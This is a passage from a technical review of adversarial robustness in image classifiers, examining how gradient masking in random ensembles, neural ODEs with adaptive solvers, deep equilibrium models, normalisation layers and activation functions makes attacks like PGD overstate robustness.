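AutoAttack also overstated the robustness of the single models, by 17 to 26 points, even though these models had no random parts and AutoAttack included Square Attack. The masking gap is smaller in the last row mainly because that classifier is more robust to begin with.

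AutoAttack can cope with the randomness of random ensembles when the gradients are usable. Boytsov and colleagues tested this on ensembles without front ends, built from three architectures (a ResNet-152, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer). Plain PGD left 64–67% accuracy, well above the 30–52% that the members averaged when attacked separately. AutoAttack left 29–47%, slightly below the members' average.

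AutoAttack's advice makes the combined problem worse. When the package detects a random model, it prints an easily overlooked warning that recommends a special version containing only gradient attacks. A user who follows this advice loses Square Attack, which Boytsov and colleagues had to add back by hand.

Even when built from classifiers with no adversarial training, the best ensembles scored 74% on CIFAR-10 and 63% on ImageNet under these attacks. At the time, the best models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, scored 71.1% and 59.6%. BPDA reduced the ensembles' accuracy to at most 5%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomized models, so these ensembles could not have topped the list, but a researcher running AutoAttack privately could easily have believed the higher scores.

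### Networks that solve differential equations

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) treats the residual block xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + f(xₖ) as one coarse step of a continuous process:

dx/dt = f(x(t))

The block's input is the state at time 0, and its output is the state at a later time, usually 1. A numerical solver computes the path between them. The simplest solver, Euler's method, repeatedly adds h · f(x) to the state x, where h is the step size. With h = 1, each step is the same as the residual block.

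Several papers have argued that neural ODEs resist adversarial examples naturally. *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) reasons that smaller steps limit how much an error in the input can grow, and reports that neural ODEs are more robust than ResNets. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, went further and designed a block that they could prove stable. Its state has two parts, x and z, which influence each other through the same weights with opposite signs:

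dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)
dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

where σ is the activation function and γ is a small damping constant. In the simplest case, with one number in each part, W = 1, no activation and no damping, the equations become dz/dt = x and dx/dt = −z. These rotate the point (x, z) around the origin, so two inputs that start 0.1 apart stay 0.1 apart forever.

The theorem guarantees that two outputs stay within any chosen distance of each other for all time if their inputs are close enough. But the required input distance may be smaller than an attacker's budget. The theorem also assumes that the damping γ is positive, while the experiments set it to zero.

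Huang and colleagues replaced only the first convolution of a ten-layer ResNet with a stabilised block and trained the network normally on CIFAR-10. In their first results, it reached 91.57% accuracy on clean images and 62.35% under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The same ResNet adversarially trained with TRADES scored lower on both, at 76.29% and 45.24%.

### Adaptive step sizes

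These networks used Dopri5, a solver that chooses its own step sizes. Each step works roughly as follows:

1. Compute two estimates of the next state, one by a fourth-order formula and one by a more accurate fifth-order formula.
2. Divide the difference between them by the tolerance, to get an error score.
3. If the score is 1 or less, accept the step. Otherwise go back and try again.
4. Multiply the step size by about 0.9 × (1/score)^(1/5), within fixed limits, for the next attempt.

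If the score is 32, the solver rejects the step and retries with one 0.45 times as long. If the score is 1/32, it accepts the step and makes the next one 1.8 times as long.

The step sizes therefore depend on the image, so an attack that changes the image also changes the calculation. Huang and colleagues recorded this on a standard neural ODE. At a tolerance of 0.1, the solver's one intermediate stop moved from time 0.262 after one PGD iteration to 0.244 after 1,000. At a tolerance of 0.001, the solver had added an extra step by the end. Adding a step is an abrupt change, so a network with an adaptive solver isn't fully differentiable in practice, even if every layer is.

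To test whether the solver was responsible for the robustness, they trained versions of a larger network, a wide ResNet with a stabilised first block, using different solvers. They did the same with a standard neural ODE.

| Network | Solver | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised block | Euler, fixed step | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised block | RK4, fixed step | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
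| Stabilised block | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Stabilised block | Dopri5, tolerance 0.01 | 93.98% | 64.66% | 46.40% |
| Stabilised block | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Standard neural ODE | Euler, fixed step | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard neural ODE | RK4, fixed step | 87.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard neural ODE | Dopri5, tolerance 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
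| Standard neural ODE | Dopri5, tolerance 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

With two other adaptive solvers, the stabilised block had between 57.68% and 67.06% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The block thus resisted PGD with every adaptive solver tested, but not with either fixed-step solver, one of which (RK4) is a fourth-order method.

The failure of Euler's method is weaker evidence than the failure of RK4, because a coarse solver can destroy the stability of the underlying equations. In the rotation example, one Euler step of length 1 multiplies the distance between two points by about 1.41, while an RK4 step multiplies it by 0.994. The rotation has much simpler weights than a trained network, however, so a trained network may behave differently.

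Huang and colleagues attribute the masking to the solver's tolerance, because a loose tolerance lets the step sizes vary more, which disturbs the gradient. With Dopri5, making the tolerance a hundred times stricter did lower the stabilised block's accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only by about seven points, when it should have removed most of the effect. For the other two adaptive solvers, accuracy was highest at the middle tolerance of 0.01. The networks were trained separately, so training may account for some of the differences. A cleaner experiment would keep one trained network and change the solver only for the attacker's gradient.

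### CW and SPSA

Whatever the exact cause, the robustness was mostly illusory. Huang and colleagues showed this by running two other attacks on the smaller ten-layer networks: CW, Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack, and SPSA, which needs no gradients.

| Ten-layer network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised first block | 91.57% | 62.35% | 0% | 11.68% |
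| Stabilised blocks throughout | 89.36% | 61.62% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Ordinary ResNet with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

The SPSA attack was fairly weak, with 20 iterations and 32 random patterns per estimate. It did much worse than PGD against the TRADES network, as a gradient-free attack normally should, but beat PGD by about 50 points on both stabilised networks.

CW also follows gradients through the adaptive solver, yet it reduced the first network's accuracy to 0%, so the solver can't have destroyed all the information in the gradient. The cross-entropy loss that PGD used may be partly responsible, since very confident predictions can shrink its gradient, as a later section explains. But PGD used the same loss on the fixed-step networks and succeeded on every image, so the masking may need both the adaptive solver and the cross-entropy loss.

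A later stabilised network fared similarly. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, 2021) presented SODEF, which passes a classifier's features through an ODE whose solutions settle at stable points, so that a clean image and a slightly altered one should end in the same place. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) tested it on top of a TRADES classifier. Adding SODEF slightly lowered accuracy on adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone.

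The original claims still appear in recent work, despite these tests. The literature review in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) lists a provably stable neural ODE as robust without adversarial training, and another method that gains robustness by using different solver tolerances in training and testing. Given Huang and colleagues' results, any gain from changing solver tolerances needs to be tested with a gradient-free attack before it can be called robustness.

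To reduce the network's sensitivity directly, *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) measures how fast tiny differences between inputs grow on the way to the output, and penalises fast growth during training. This is a sensible target because growth is largest near the boundaries between classes. But like the CLEVER score, the method measures slope only at particular points, so it could miss steep slopes in between.

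### Deep equilibrium models

A deep equilibrium model, or DEQ, has a single layer f instead of a stack. In principle it applies this layer over and over, feeding in the image x each time, until the output stops changing. The final state z\* satisfies z\* = f(z\*; x). In practice a numerical solver looks for z\* directly. The gradient also takes a shortcut. Instead of going back through the solver's iterations, the software uses a formula that needs only the final state:

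∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂z\* · (1 − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂x

(With many units, the 1 becomes the identity matrix.) Researchers call this the exact gradient, but it is exact only if the solver has reached a fixed point.

The formula can give a slope with the wrong sign, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let f(z; x) = −1.5z + x. The fixed point is z\* = 0.4x, and the formula gives a slope of 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4. But if the network starts from z = 0 and applies f eight times, the values swing more and more widely, and the eighth is −9.85x. The network's actual output has a slope of −9.85, so an attacker who uses the formula moves in the wrong direction every time.

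Yang, Pang and Liu (2023) report a real case in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*. They adversarially trained a deep equilibrium model about the size of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the exact gradient and limiting the solver to eight iterations. The solver never converged, and at every iteration, applying the layer again changed the state by more than 75% of its size.

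| Attack on the unsettled DEQ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD, 10 steps, "exact" gradient | 79.97% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, "exact" gradient | 80.10% |
| PGD, 10 steps, unrolled gradient | 37.07% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps, unrolled gradient | 36.39% |
| Square Attack | 5.95% |

The network was slightly more accurate on images perturbed by PGD with the "exact" gradient than on clean images. The unrolled gradient comes from running a few more iterations after the solver stops and backpropagating through them. PGD was more effective with this gradient, but still far less effective than Square Attack.

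This fault has a known fix, unlike the masking in the front-end network. When Yang and colleagues trained the model with 18 forward and 20 backward iterations, the solver converged. PGD reduced accuracy to 39.92% with the exact gradient and 40.00% with the unrolled one, while Square Attack reduced it to 47.20%. The white-box attack was therefore stronger than the black-box attack, as is normal. Training with the unrolled gradient also kept the model convergent, even with eight iterations, but stronger penalties on the layer's sensitivity did not.

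They describe a second kind of obfuscation that remains even when the solver converges. A defender can classify the image from one of the solver's intermediate states instead of its final state. On a model with 50 iterations, PGD aimed at the final state left 75.25% accuracy for the best intermediate state, while PGD with a gradient estimated partway through the solver left 12.44%. The first attack's failure is closer to attacking the wrong output than to having a bad gradient, and the remedy is to differentiate the state the defender uses.

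With its best defence, which averages all the states, the DEQ kept 47.12% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 48.51% for a ResNet-18 of similar size. For a larger pair, the figures were 51.70% and 52.19%. The DEQs therefore showed no visible advantage, and the true gap may be wider, because AutoAttack was weaker than ten-step PGD on both DEQs, which suggests that their gradients were still misleading.

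Earlier evaluations of DEQs had the same weakness. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained With Equilibrium Propagation?* (2024) notes that several relied on approximate gradients, and concludes that DEQs on their own are not robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports DEQs that outperform ordinary networks, using a method that also updates the input while the solver runs. An attacker has to differentiate through these updates too, so the result depends heavily on how well the attack handled them.

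*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) has since introduced a version that has an exact gradient and needs far fewer evaluations of the layer. This would remove the error in the formula, but it would not rule out the kind of masking that the differentiable front end shows.

### Three different faults

The three types of network look alike under PGD, but an attacker needs a different remedy for each.

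| | Front end and frozen classifier | Neural ODE with adaptive solver | DEQ that has not converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the gradient | Apparently correct at each point, but a poor guide | Disturbed as the solver changes its steps | Wrong, because the formula assumes a fixed point |
| Is the cause known? | No | Partly | Yes |
| What exposes the masking | BPDA, transfer, often Square Attack | CW, SPSA | Square Attack, unrolled gradient |
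| Repair | Leave the front end out of the gradient | Change the loss or estimate the gradient | Run the solver until it converges, or unroll it |

The DEQ's fault fits Athalye and colleagues' category of shattered gradients, which includes incorrect gradients, and the neural ODE's fault fits it to some extent. The front end is the clearest case of a network whose ordinary gradient is computed correctly but doesn't help an attacker. It is also the hardest to notice from the architecture, because all its parts are standard.

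Training alone can produce a similar effect, without a front end or solver. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 by reinforcement learning. The network samples a label from its own predicted probabilities, or sometimes picks one entirely at random, and receives a reward if the label is right. Accuracy under PGD was 56%, against 5% for the same architecture with ordinary training, while clean accuracy fell by two or three points. The gradients were smaller and their directions unstable. Adversarial examples made on the ordinarily trained network still fooled the one trained by reinforcement learning, so Zou and colleagues conclude that the vulnerable regions remain.

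They also combined reinforcement learning with adversarial training and got 36.27% accuracy under APGD-CE, compared with 24.87% for adversarial training alone. Reinforcement learning weakens gradient attacks by itself, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain is real robustness. They report that the combination also did better under transferred and query-only attacks, which makes it more likely that some of the gain is real.

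## Does normalisation make attacks easier?

Normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values as it runs, mainly to make training faster and more stable. Batch normalisation, the usual kind in image classifiers, also tends to raise accuracy on clean images. But with ordinary training, networks that use it are usually easier to attack than the same networks without it. The extra weakness seems mostly real, although some comparisons overstate it because their attacks worked badly on the unnormalised networks.

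### Rescaling the gradient

Batch normalisation treats each channel of a layer (the output of one convolutional filter) separately. If h is a value in the channel, the layer returns

y = γ · (h − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. With μ and σ fixed, the derivative is

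∂y/∂h = γ / √(σ² + c)

If γ is 1, the layer multiplies the gradient by about 10 in a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1, and by 0.25 in a channel with a standard deviation of 4. These unequal factors change how much each channel contributes to the input gradient, which can change its signs and therefore the steps that FGSM and PGD take. A factor common to all channels would not change the signs or the steps.

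*On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (Walter, Stutz and Schiele, 2022) describes a batch normalisation layer with fixed statistics as a single linear step, mh + b. An engineer can fold this step into the convolution before it, much as RepVGG folds away its skip connections, without changing the input gradient. An unnormalised network could therefore compute the same function as a trained batch-normalised one, so any difference in robustness must come from what the network learned in training.

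Normalisation also changes how the size of a weight affects the slope. Suppose a layer computes h = wx, where x has standard deviation s across the images. Then h has standard deviation |w|s, so after normalisation the slope with respect to x is ±γ/s, whatever the size of w. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, normally keeps a network's slopes gentle, but here shrinking w doesn't change the slope.

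### Training mode and test mode

During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and keeps running averages of them. At test time it uses the stored averages. An attack on the finished network should therefore run with the network in test mode, because leaving it in training mode distorts the attack.

Suppose one channel has the values 1, 2, 3 and 6 for a batch of four images, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1.87. If an attack adds 1 to all four values, training mode recomputes the mean as 4 and subtracts it, so the outputs stay the same. In test mode, with a stored mean of 3 and standard deviation of 1.87, every output rises by 0.53. An attack in training mode therefore gets no gradient towards this shift, even if the shift would fool the network in test mode.

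Every forward pass in training mode also updates the stored averages, so the attack alters the network it is attacking. Zimmermann and colleagues' planted-weakness test exposed this coding mistake.

The mode matters much less when generating examples for adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the two modes on six architectures with CIFAR-10. Generating the training examples in test mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points, but changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points.

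### The same networks with and without batch normalisation

*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva et al., 2019) trained networks on clean images with and without batch normalisation and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD. It mostly used VGG, a plain stack of convolutions that predates batch normalisation and so doesn't depend on it. It also tested a wide ResNet. The version of this network without batch normalisation used Fixup, an initialisation method that lets residual networks train with little normalisation, but still had one batch normalisation layer near the output. For ImageNet, it used pretrained networks from a public library and counted a prediction as correct if the true class was among the top five.

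| Network and dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | PGD, without | PGD, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN (house numbers) | 92.60% | 94.46% | 27.1% | 10% |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% | 88.7% | 52.9% | 35.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 95.9% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet (top five) | 88.63% | 89.81% | 37.12% | 26.12% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet (top five) | 90.38% | 91.52% | 32.81% | 21.96% |
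| VGG-19, ImageNet (top five) | 90.88% | 91.84% | 34.19% | 24.49% |

An undefended network kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD, which is high, but the attack budget was small. The CIFAR-10 budget was 0.03 on pixel values from −2 to 2, or about 2/255 on the usual scale. The ImageNet budget was about 0.6/255. These tests show how small a perturbation can start to reduce accuracy, and none of the networks would be likely to stay accurate at the larger budgets normally used.

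On ImageNet, batch normalisation lowered top-five accuracy under PGD by 8.5 to 11 points, but top-one accuracy, the stricter measure, by only 2.4 to 4.2. DenseNet-121 uses batch normalisation and still kept 34.75% top-five accuracy, more than the unnormalised VGG-16, so other design choices seem to matter as much.

Batch normalisation makes it possible to train deeper networks, but the extra depth did not make up for the lost robustness. The unnormalised VGG8 kept 55.6% accuracy under attack in a longer CIFAR-10 training run, while no normalised VGG of up to 19 layers kept more than 43.8%. Adding a single batch normalisation layer to a small fully connected MNIST network lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 66.7% to 22.9%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Weight decay helped both kinds of network but did not close the gap. On digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, it raised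 accuracy from 53.2% to 87.9% without batch normalisation and from 8.6% to 66.2% with it.

### More robust, or harder for PGD?

Galloway and colleagues wrote that they did not intend their tests as a formal security evaluation. Their PGD started from the original image, without random restarts, and they ran no gradient-free attack. When they doubled the number of steps against a batch-normalised VGG16, accuracy fell only from 28.9% to 28.5%. The same check on an unnormalised network would have been more useful, because gradient masking there would make batch normalisation look worse than it is.

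To test for masking they ran a transfer analysis on ImageNet, using a larger budget. The table gives the top-one accuracy that remained.

| Examples computed on | VGG-11, without | VGG-11, with | VGG-13, without | VGG-13, with | VGG-19, without | VGG-19, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, without | 1.2% | 42.4% | 37.8% | 42.9% | 47.9% | 53.8% |
| VGG-11, with | 58.8% | 0.3% | 58.2% | 45.0% | 64.4% | 58.7% |

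Galloway and colleagues compare the 42.4% with the 58.8%. Examples from the unnormalised network hurt the normalised one more than the normalised network's examples hurt the unnormalised one. This agrees with the white-box results, and they conclude that masking was not a factor. But this comparison changes both the source and the target. With the source held fixed, examples from the unnormalised VGG-11 hurt the unnormalised VGG-13 more than the normalised one, and examples from the normalised VGG-11 hurt the normalised VGG-13 more. Examples transfer better between networks of the same kind, so the transfer figures don't show which kind is more robust.

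The white-box figures in the same table are better evidence against masking. The white-box attack left the unnormalised VGG-11 with 1.2% accuracy, while transferred examples left it with 58.8%. If the network were badly masked, transferred examples would lower its accuracy more than the white-box attack.

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) give further evidence that unnormalised networks have useful gradients in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. They measured the cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a slightly altered copy, where 1 means that the two gradients point the same way. Batch normalisation lowered this similarity throughout ordinary training. PGD works best when neighbouring gradients agree, so by this measure the unnormalised networks should be easier to attack. Their gradients also produced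 better transfer attacks. Examples computed on a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation fooled Inception V3 72.1% of the time, compared with 34.2% for examples computed on a ResNet-50 with it.

Even so, PGD exaggerated how much batch normalisation weakened some residual networks. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget, Benz and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 29.24% accuracy under PGD without batch normalisation and 9.15% with it. When they switched to Carlini and Wagner's logit-based loss, the figures were 17.09% and 8.72%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 8. Changing the loss made almost no difference to the same two networks under an L∞ budget of 1/255.

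*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) provides a second case. On CIFAR-10, a network with Fixup kept 39.0% accuracy under PGD, against 23.8% with batch normalisation. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, Fixup did worse, with 17.9% against 23.7%. The two attacks limit the perturbation in different ways, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a real advantage for Fixup should not disappear when the attack changes.

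Normalisation probably does make VGG networks more vulnerable at small perturbation budgets. The size of the effect in residual networks remains uncertain, and running the full AutoAttack on matched pairs would be a simple way to measure it.

### Exploding gradients

Galloway and colleagues connect their results with a theory of very wide networks in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019). The paper shows that batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth in a fully connected network at initialisation. This happens at any weight scale and, under mild conditions, with any activation function. With ReLUs and large batches, the squared length of the gradient grows by a factor of π/(π − 1), or about 1.467, per layer.

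A short calculation gives the same number. Take random weights with variance 1/N, where N is the number of units per layer.

- After normalisation, a unit's values are roughly normal, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The ReLU sets the negative half to zero. The result has a mean square of ½ and a mean of 1/√(2π), so its variance is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341.
- On the way back, the ReLU passes on half of the squared gradient, and the next normalisation layer divides it by the variance. The product is 0.5 / 0.341 = 1.467.

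Without normalisation, weights with variance 2/N keep the factor at exactly 1, as in Balduzzi and colleagues' plain networks. Batch normalisation raises the factor above 1 because it subtracts the mean and then divides by the smaller spread that remains. The gradient becomes about 4.6 times longer over 8 layers and about 14,000 times longer over 50.

Larger gradients don't improve PGD's steps, but they mean the loss rises faster for a given change in the image, which would be a real vulnerability.

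The theory is a weak explanation for trained networks. It assumes training-mode statistics and no skip connections, and Yang and colleagues found that the gradients became far more uniform after a single training step. It also predicts more harm in deeper networks, but in Galloway and colleagues' longer CIFAR-10 runs, batch normalisation lowered accuracy under PGD by 15.0 points at 8 layers, 9.9 at 11 and 11.8 at 13. Growth over many layers also can't explain the damage from a single layer in the MNIST network.

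### Non-robust features

Benz and colleagues propose that batch normalisation changes which patterns a network relies on. They call a pattern a useful feature if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it still correlates with the label after the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust otherwise. If they are right, the network is truly vulnerable, because an attacker can reverse the patterns it depends on with a very small change to the input.

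One test of this used training images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation learned the robust features first, and its predictions matched them on about 80% of images at the peak, before it largely switched to the non-robust ones. Without batch normalisation, the network kept following the robust features. On a dataset with only non-robust features, the unnormalised network never exceeded chance accuracy (10% for ten classes), while the normalised one began to learn after about 25 passes through the data.

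That last result may partly show that unnormalised networks are harder to train, since a network that learns nothing provides no evidence about which features it would rely on. The experiment with conflicting features is more convincing because both networks learned something. Benz and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but the normalisation formula suggests one. A channel that responds to a faint pattern has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it amplifies that pattern to the same scale as the strong ones. If so, steep gradients and non-robust features would be two descriptions of the same effect.

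### Shifted statistics

Awais and colleagues attribute the added vulnerability to the averages that batch normalisation stores during training. These averages come from clean images, so they no longer fit when an attack shifts the values inside the network. Without retraining anything, Awais and colleagues replaced the stored averages with the mean and standard deviation of the test batch, usually 128 attacked images. On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD from 23.1% to 46.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%. A version without normalisation had 29.0% accuracy under PGD, so they concluded that the vulnerability added by batch normalisation had disappeared.

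The paper doesn't report whether the attack was recomputed for the network with the new statistics. If it wasn't, the examples targeted a different function, and part of the gain comes from their failure to transfer. Batch statistics also cancel any shift that all the images share, as in the four-image example, and here every image in the batch was attacked. An attacker who put one altered image into a batch of clean ones would face different conditions.

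Two other experiments are strong evidence against this explanation for ordinary networks. Walter and colleagues took a normally trained ResNet-20 and recomputed its stored averages on adversarial examples. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was at most 0.4%. When they also retrained γ and β on adversarial examples, accuracy rose to 29.5%, compared with 41.6% for full adversarial training. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, similarly refitted the normalisation layers of a clean-trained ImageNet network on adversarial images and measured 0% accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD.

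Awais and colleagues then designed a replacement, RobustNorm, which divides by a power of the range of values instead of the standard deviation. In a ResNet-38 without adversarial training, it raised accuracy under PGD from 20.80% to 72.28%, but accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack was only 29.17%. The large gap suggests that much of the improvement under PGD comes from gradient masking.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that could separate it from the others |
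|---|---|---|
| Exploding gradients | Harm grows with the number of normalisation layers | Attack networks whose batch normalisation keeps gradients stable |
| Non-robust features | Any normalisation that helps a network learn faint patterns does harm | Train normalised and unnormalised networks on images stripped of non-robust features; the gap should close |
| Shifted statistics | Correct statistics restore robustness, and methods without stored averages are safe | Use test-batch statistics, but compute the attack through them, with one altered image per batch |

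Networks for the first test may already exist, since *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) presents a form of batch normalisation without gradient explosion. If these networks are as vulnerable as ordinary batch-normalised ones, exploding gradients cannot be the main cause of the vulnerability.

### Layer normalisation and transformers

Some alternatives to batch normalisation compute the mean and standard deviation within a single image, so they need no stored averages and behave the same way in training and testing. Layer normalisation uses all the features together, instance normalisation uses each channel separately, and group normalisation uses groups of channels. If shifted statistics are what make batch normalisation vulnerable, all three should be safer than it. Benz and colleagues compared them under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25.

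| Network | None | Batch | Layer | Group | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 51.30% | 39.31% | 42.41% | 39.43% | 31.38% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 29.24% | 9.15% | 7.24% | 6.43% | 10.80% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 30.44% | 16.79% | 19.72% | 19.76% | 14.29% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.00% | 19.50% | 17.38% | 20.34% | 13.65% |

Every kind of normalisation lowered accuracy under attack in all four networks. Awais and colleagues got a different result on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, where accuracy under PGD was 30.1% with layer normalisation, slightly higher than with no normalisation. However, their unnormalised network had a clean accuracy of only 82.9%, against 89.4%, so it had fewer correct answers to lose.

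Vision transformers use layer normalisation in every block, applied to the list of features for each image patch. Because σ now depends on the input, nobody can fold the layer into its neighbours, and its derivative is more complicated. For N features, leaving out γ and the constant c, it is

∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ = (1/σ) · (1[i = j] − 1/N − yᵢyⱼ/N)

where 1[i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same feature and 0 otherwise. The two subtracted terms remove the part of the gradient that would shift all the features equally and the part that would stretch them away from their mean. With only two features, nothing is left. The values (1, 3) and (1, 5) both become (−1, 1), and the gradient is zero. But a standard vision transformer has 768 features per patch, so the layer blocks 2 directions out of 768, which is far too few to mask the gradient by itself.

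Benz and colleagues tested only convolutional networks. Transformers process images so differently that this result is at best weak evidence about whether layer normalisation makes them more vulnerable. A direct test would compare transformers trained with and without layer normalisation.

### Adversarial training

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) recommended batch normalisation for adversarial training on ImageNet, with clean and adversarial images mixed in every batch. Xie and Yuille later found that combining batch normalisation with mixed batches could fail badly. They trained a ResNet-152 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and attacked it with PGD aimed at randomly chosen wrong classes, which is easier to resist than an untargeted attack.

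| Training images | Normalisation | Accuracy under 2,000 steps of PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and adversarial | Batch | 20.9% |
| Adversarial only | Batch | 39.2% |
| Clean and adversarial | Separate batch normalisation for each kind | 38.3% |
| Clean and adversarial | Group | 39.0% |

Short attacks overstated the robustness of networks trained on mixed batches of clean and adversarial images. One such network, trained with an extra penalty that kept the logits of clean and adversarial copies similar, had 48.8% accuracy after 10 steps of PGD but 23.0% after 2,000. Accuracy levelled off under long attacks when the training images were all adversarial, or when the normalisation did not mix clean and adversarial images.

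Xie and Yuille attribute this to clean and adversarial images having different statistics, so that one shared average suits neither. This resembles Awais and colleagues' explanation but has better support here, because these networks had learned robust filters that the wrong statistics could spoil. The problem also depends on the perturbation budget, since mixed batches worked well at 8/255. Even with only adversarial images, the variance of individual batches differed from the stored variance in some channels. Using the stored statistics for the last ten passes of training raised accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%.

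Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation made no difference to robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when all the training images were adversarial. This fits their explanation that batch normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features, since adversarial training teaches the network to ignore them. *DisCoPatch* (2025), which uses batch statistics to detect unfamiliar images, still attributes batch normalisation's weaker performance in adversarial settings to the different distributions of clean and adversarial images.

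With separate normalisation, nobody knows at test time which set of statistics an image needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, avoided this choice by removing the batch normalisation layers and standardising each filter's weights. They trained ResNet-50s on mixed ImageNet batches with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Test | With batch normalisation | Without |
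|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.28% | 74.06% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 13.57% | 22.45% |
| PGD with momentum | 10.28% | 36.11% |
| APGD-CE | 7.80% | 11.96% |
| Fast AutoAttack | 6.23% | 9.36% |

The advantage under attack shrinks from 8.9 points with PGD to 3.1 with a fast version of AutoAttack that contained only the two APGD attacks. The full AutoAttack might narrow the gap further. Wang and colleagues ran Square Attack separately, but with 400 queries instead of AutoAttack's usual 5,000, so it was too weak to settle the matter. Oddly, momentum made the attack stronger on the normalised network but much weaker on the unnormalised one, which suggests that the unnormalised network's gradient changes direction more from step to step. The gain of almost 15 points on clean images doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

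## How do activation functions change attack success?

Normalisation rescales the values that reach an activation function, and the function's slope at those values is one of the factors in the input gradient. If the slope is near zero at most units, the gradient gives an attack little information. If the function is discontinuous, the gradient can be correct almost everywhere and still be useless to an attack. Two defences built on these effects had high reported accuracy under attack, but adaptive attacks removed nearly all of it. By contrast, smooth activation functions give attacks better gradients, which can make a network more robust when the attack is used in training.

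### Slopes and saturation

The table gives the slopes of common activation functions at five inputs. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and φ is its density.

| Function | Formula | Slope | x = −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | jumps | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | σ(x) | σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) | 0.007 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.007 |
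| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | σ(x) | 0.007 | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.993 |
| SiLU (or Swish) | x · σ(x) | σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)) | −0.027 | 0.072 | 0.5 | 0.928 | 1.027 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) + xφ(x) | −0.00001 | −0.083 | 0.5 | 1.083 | 1.000 |

All of these activation functions except the sigmoid pass the gradient back almost unchanged when the input is large and positive. The sigmoid flattens out, or saturates, at both ends. Even at its steepest point it multiplies the gradient by only 0.25, so ten layers shrink the gradient about a millionfold, ignoring the weights. If every unit on a path has an input of 5, three sigmoid layers multiply the gradient by 3 × 10⁻⁷ and ten multiply it by 2 × 10⁻²². Ten ReLU layers with the same inputs multiply it by 1. A step function, covered in the next section, has a slope of zero everywhere except at its jump.

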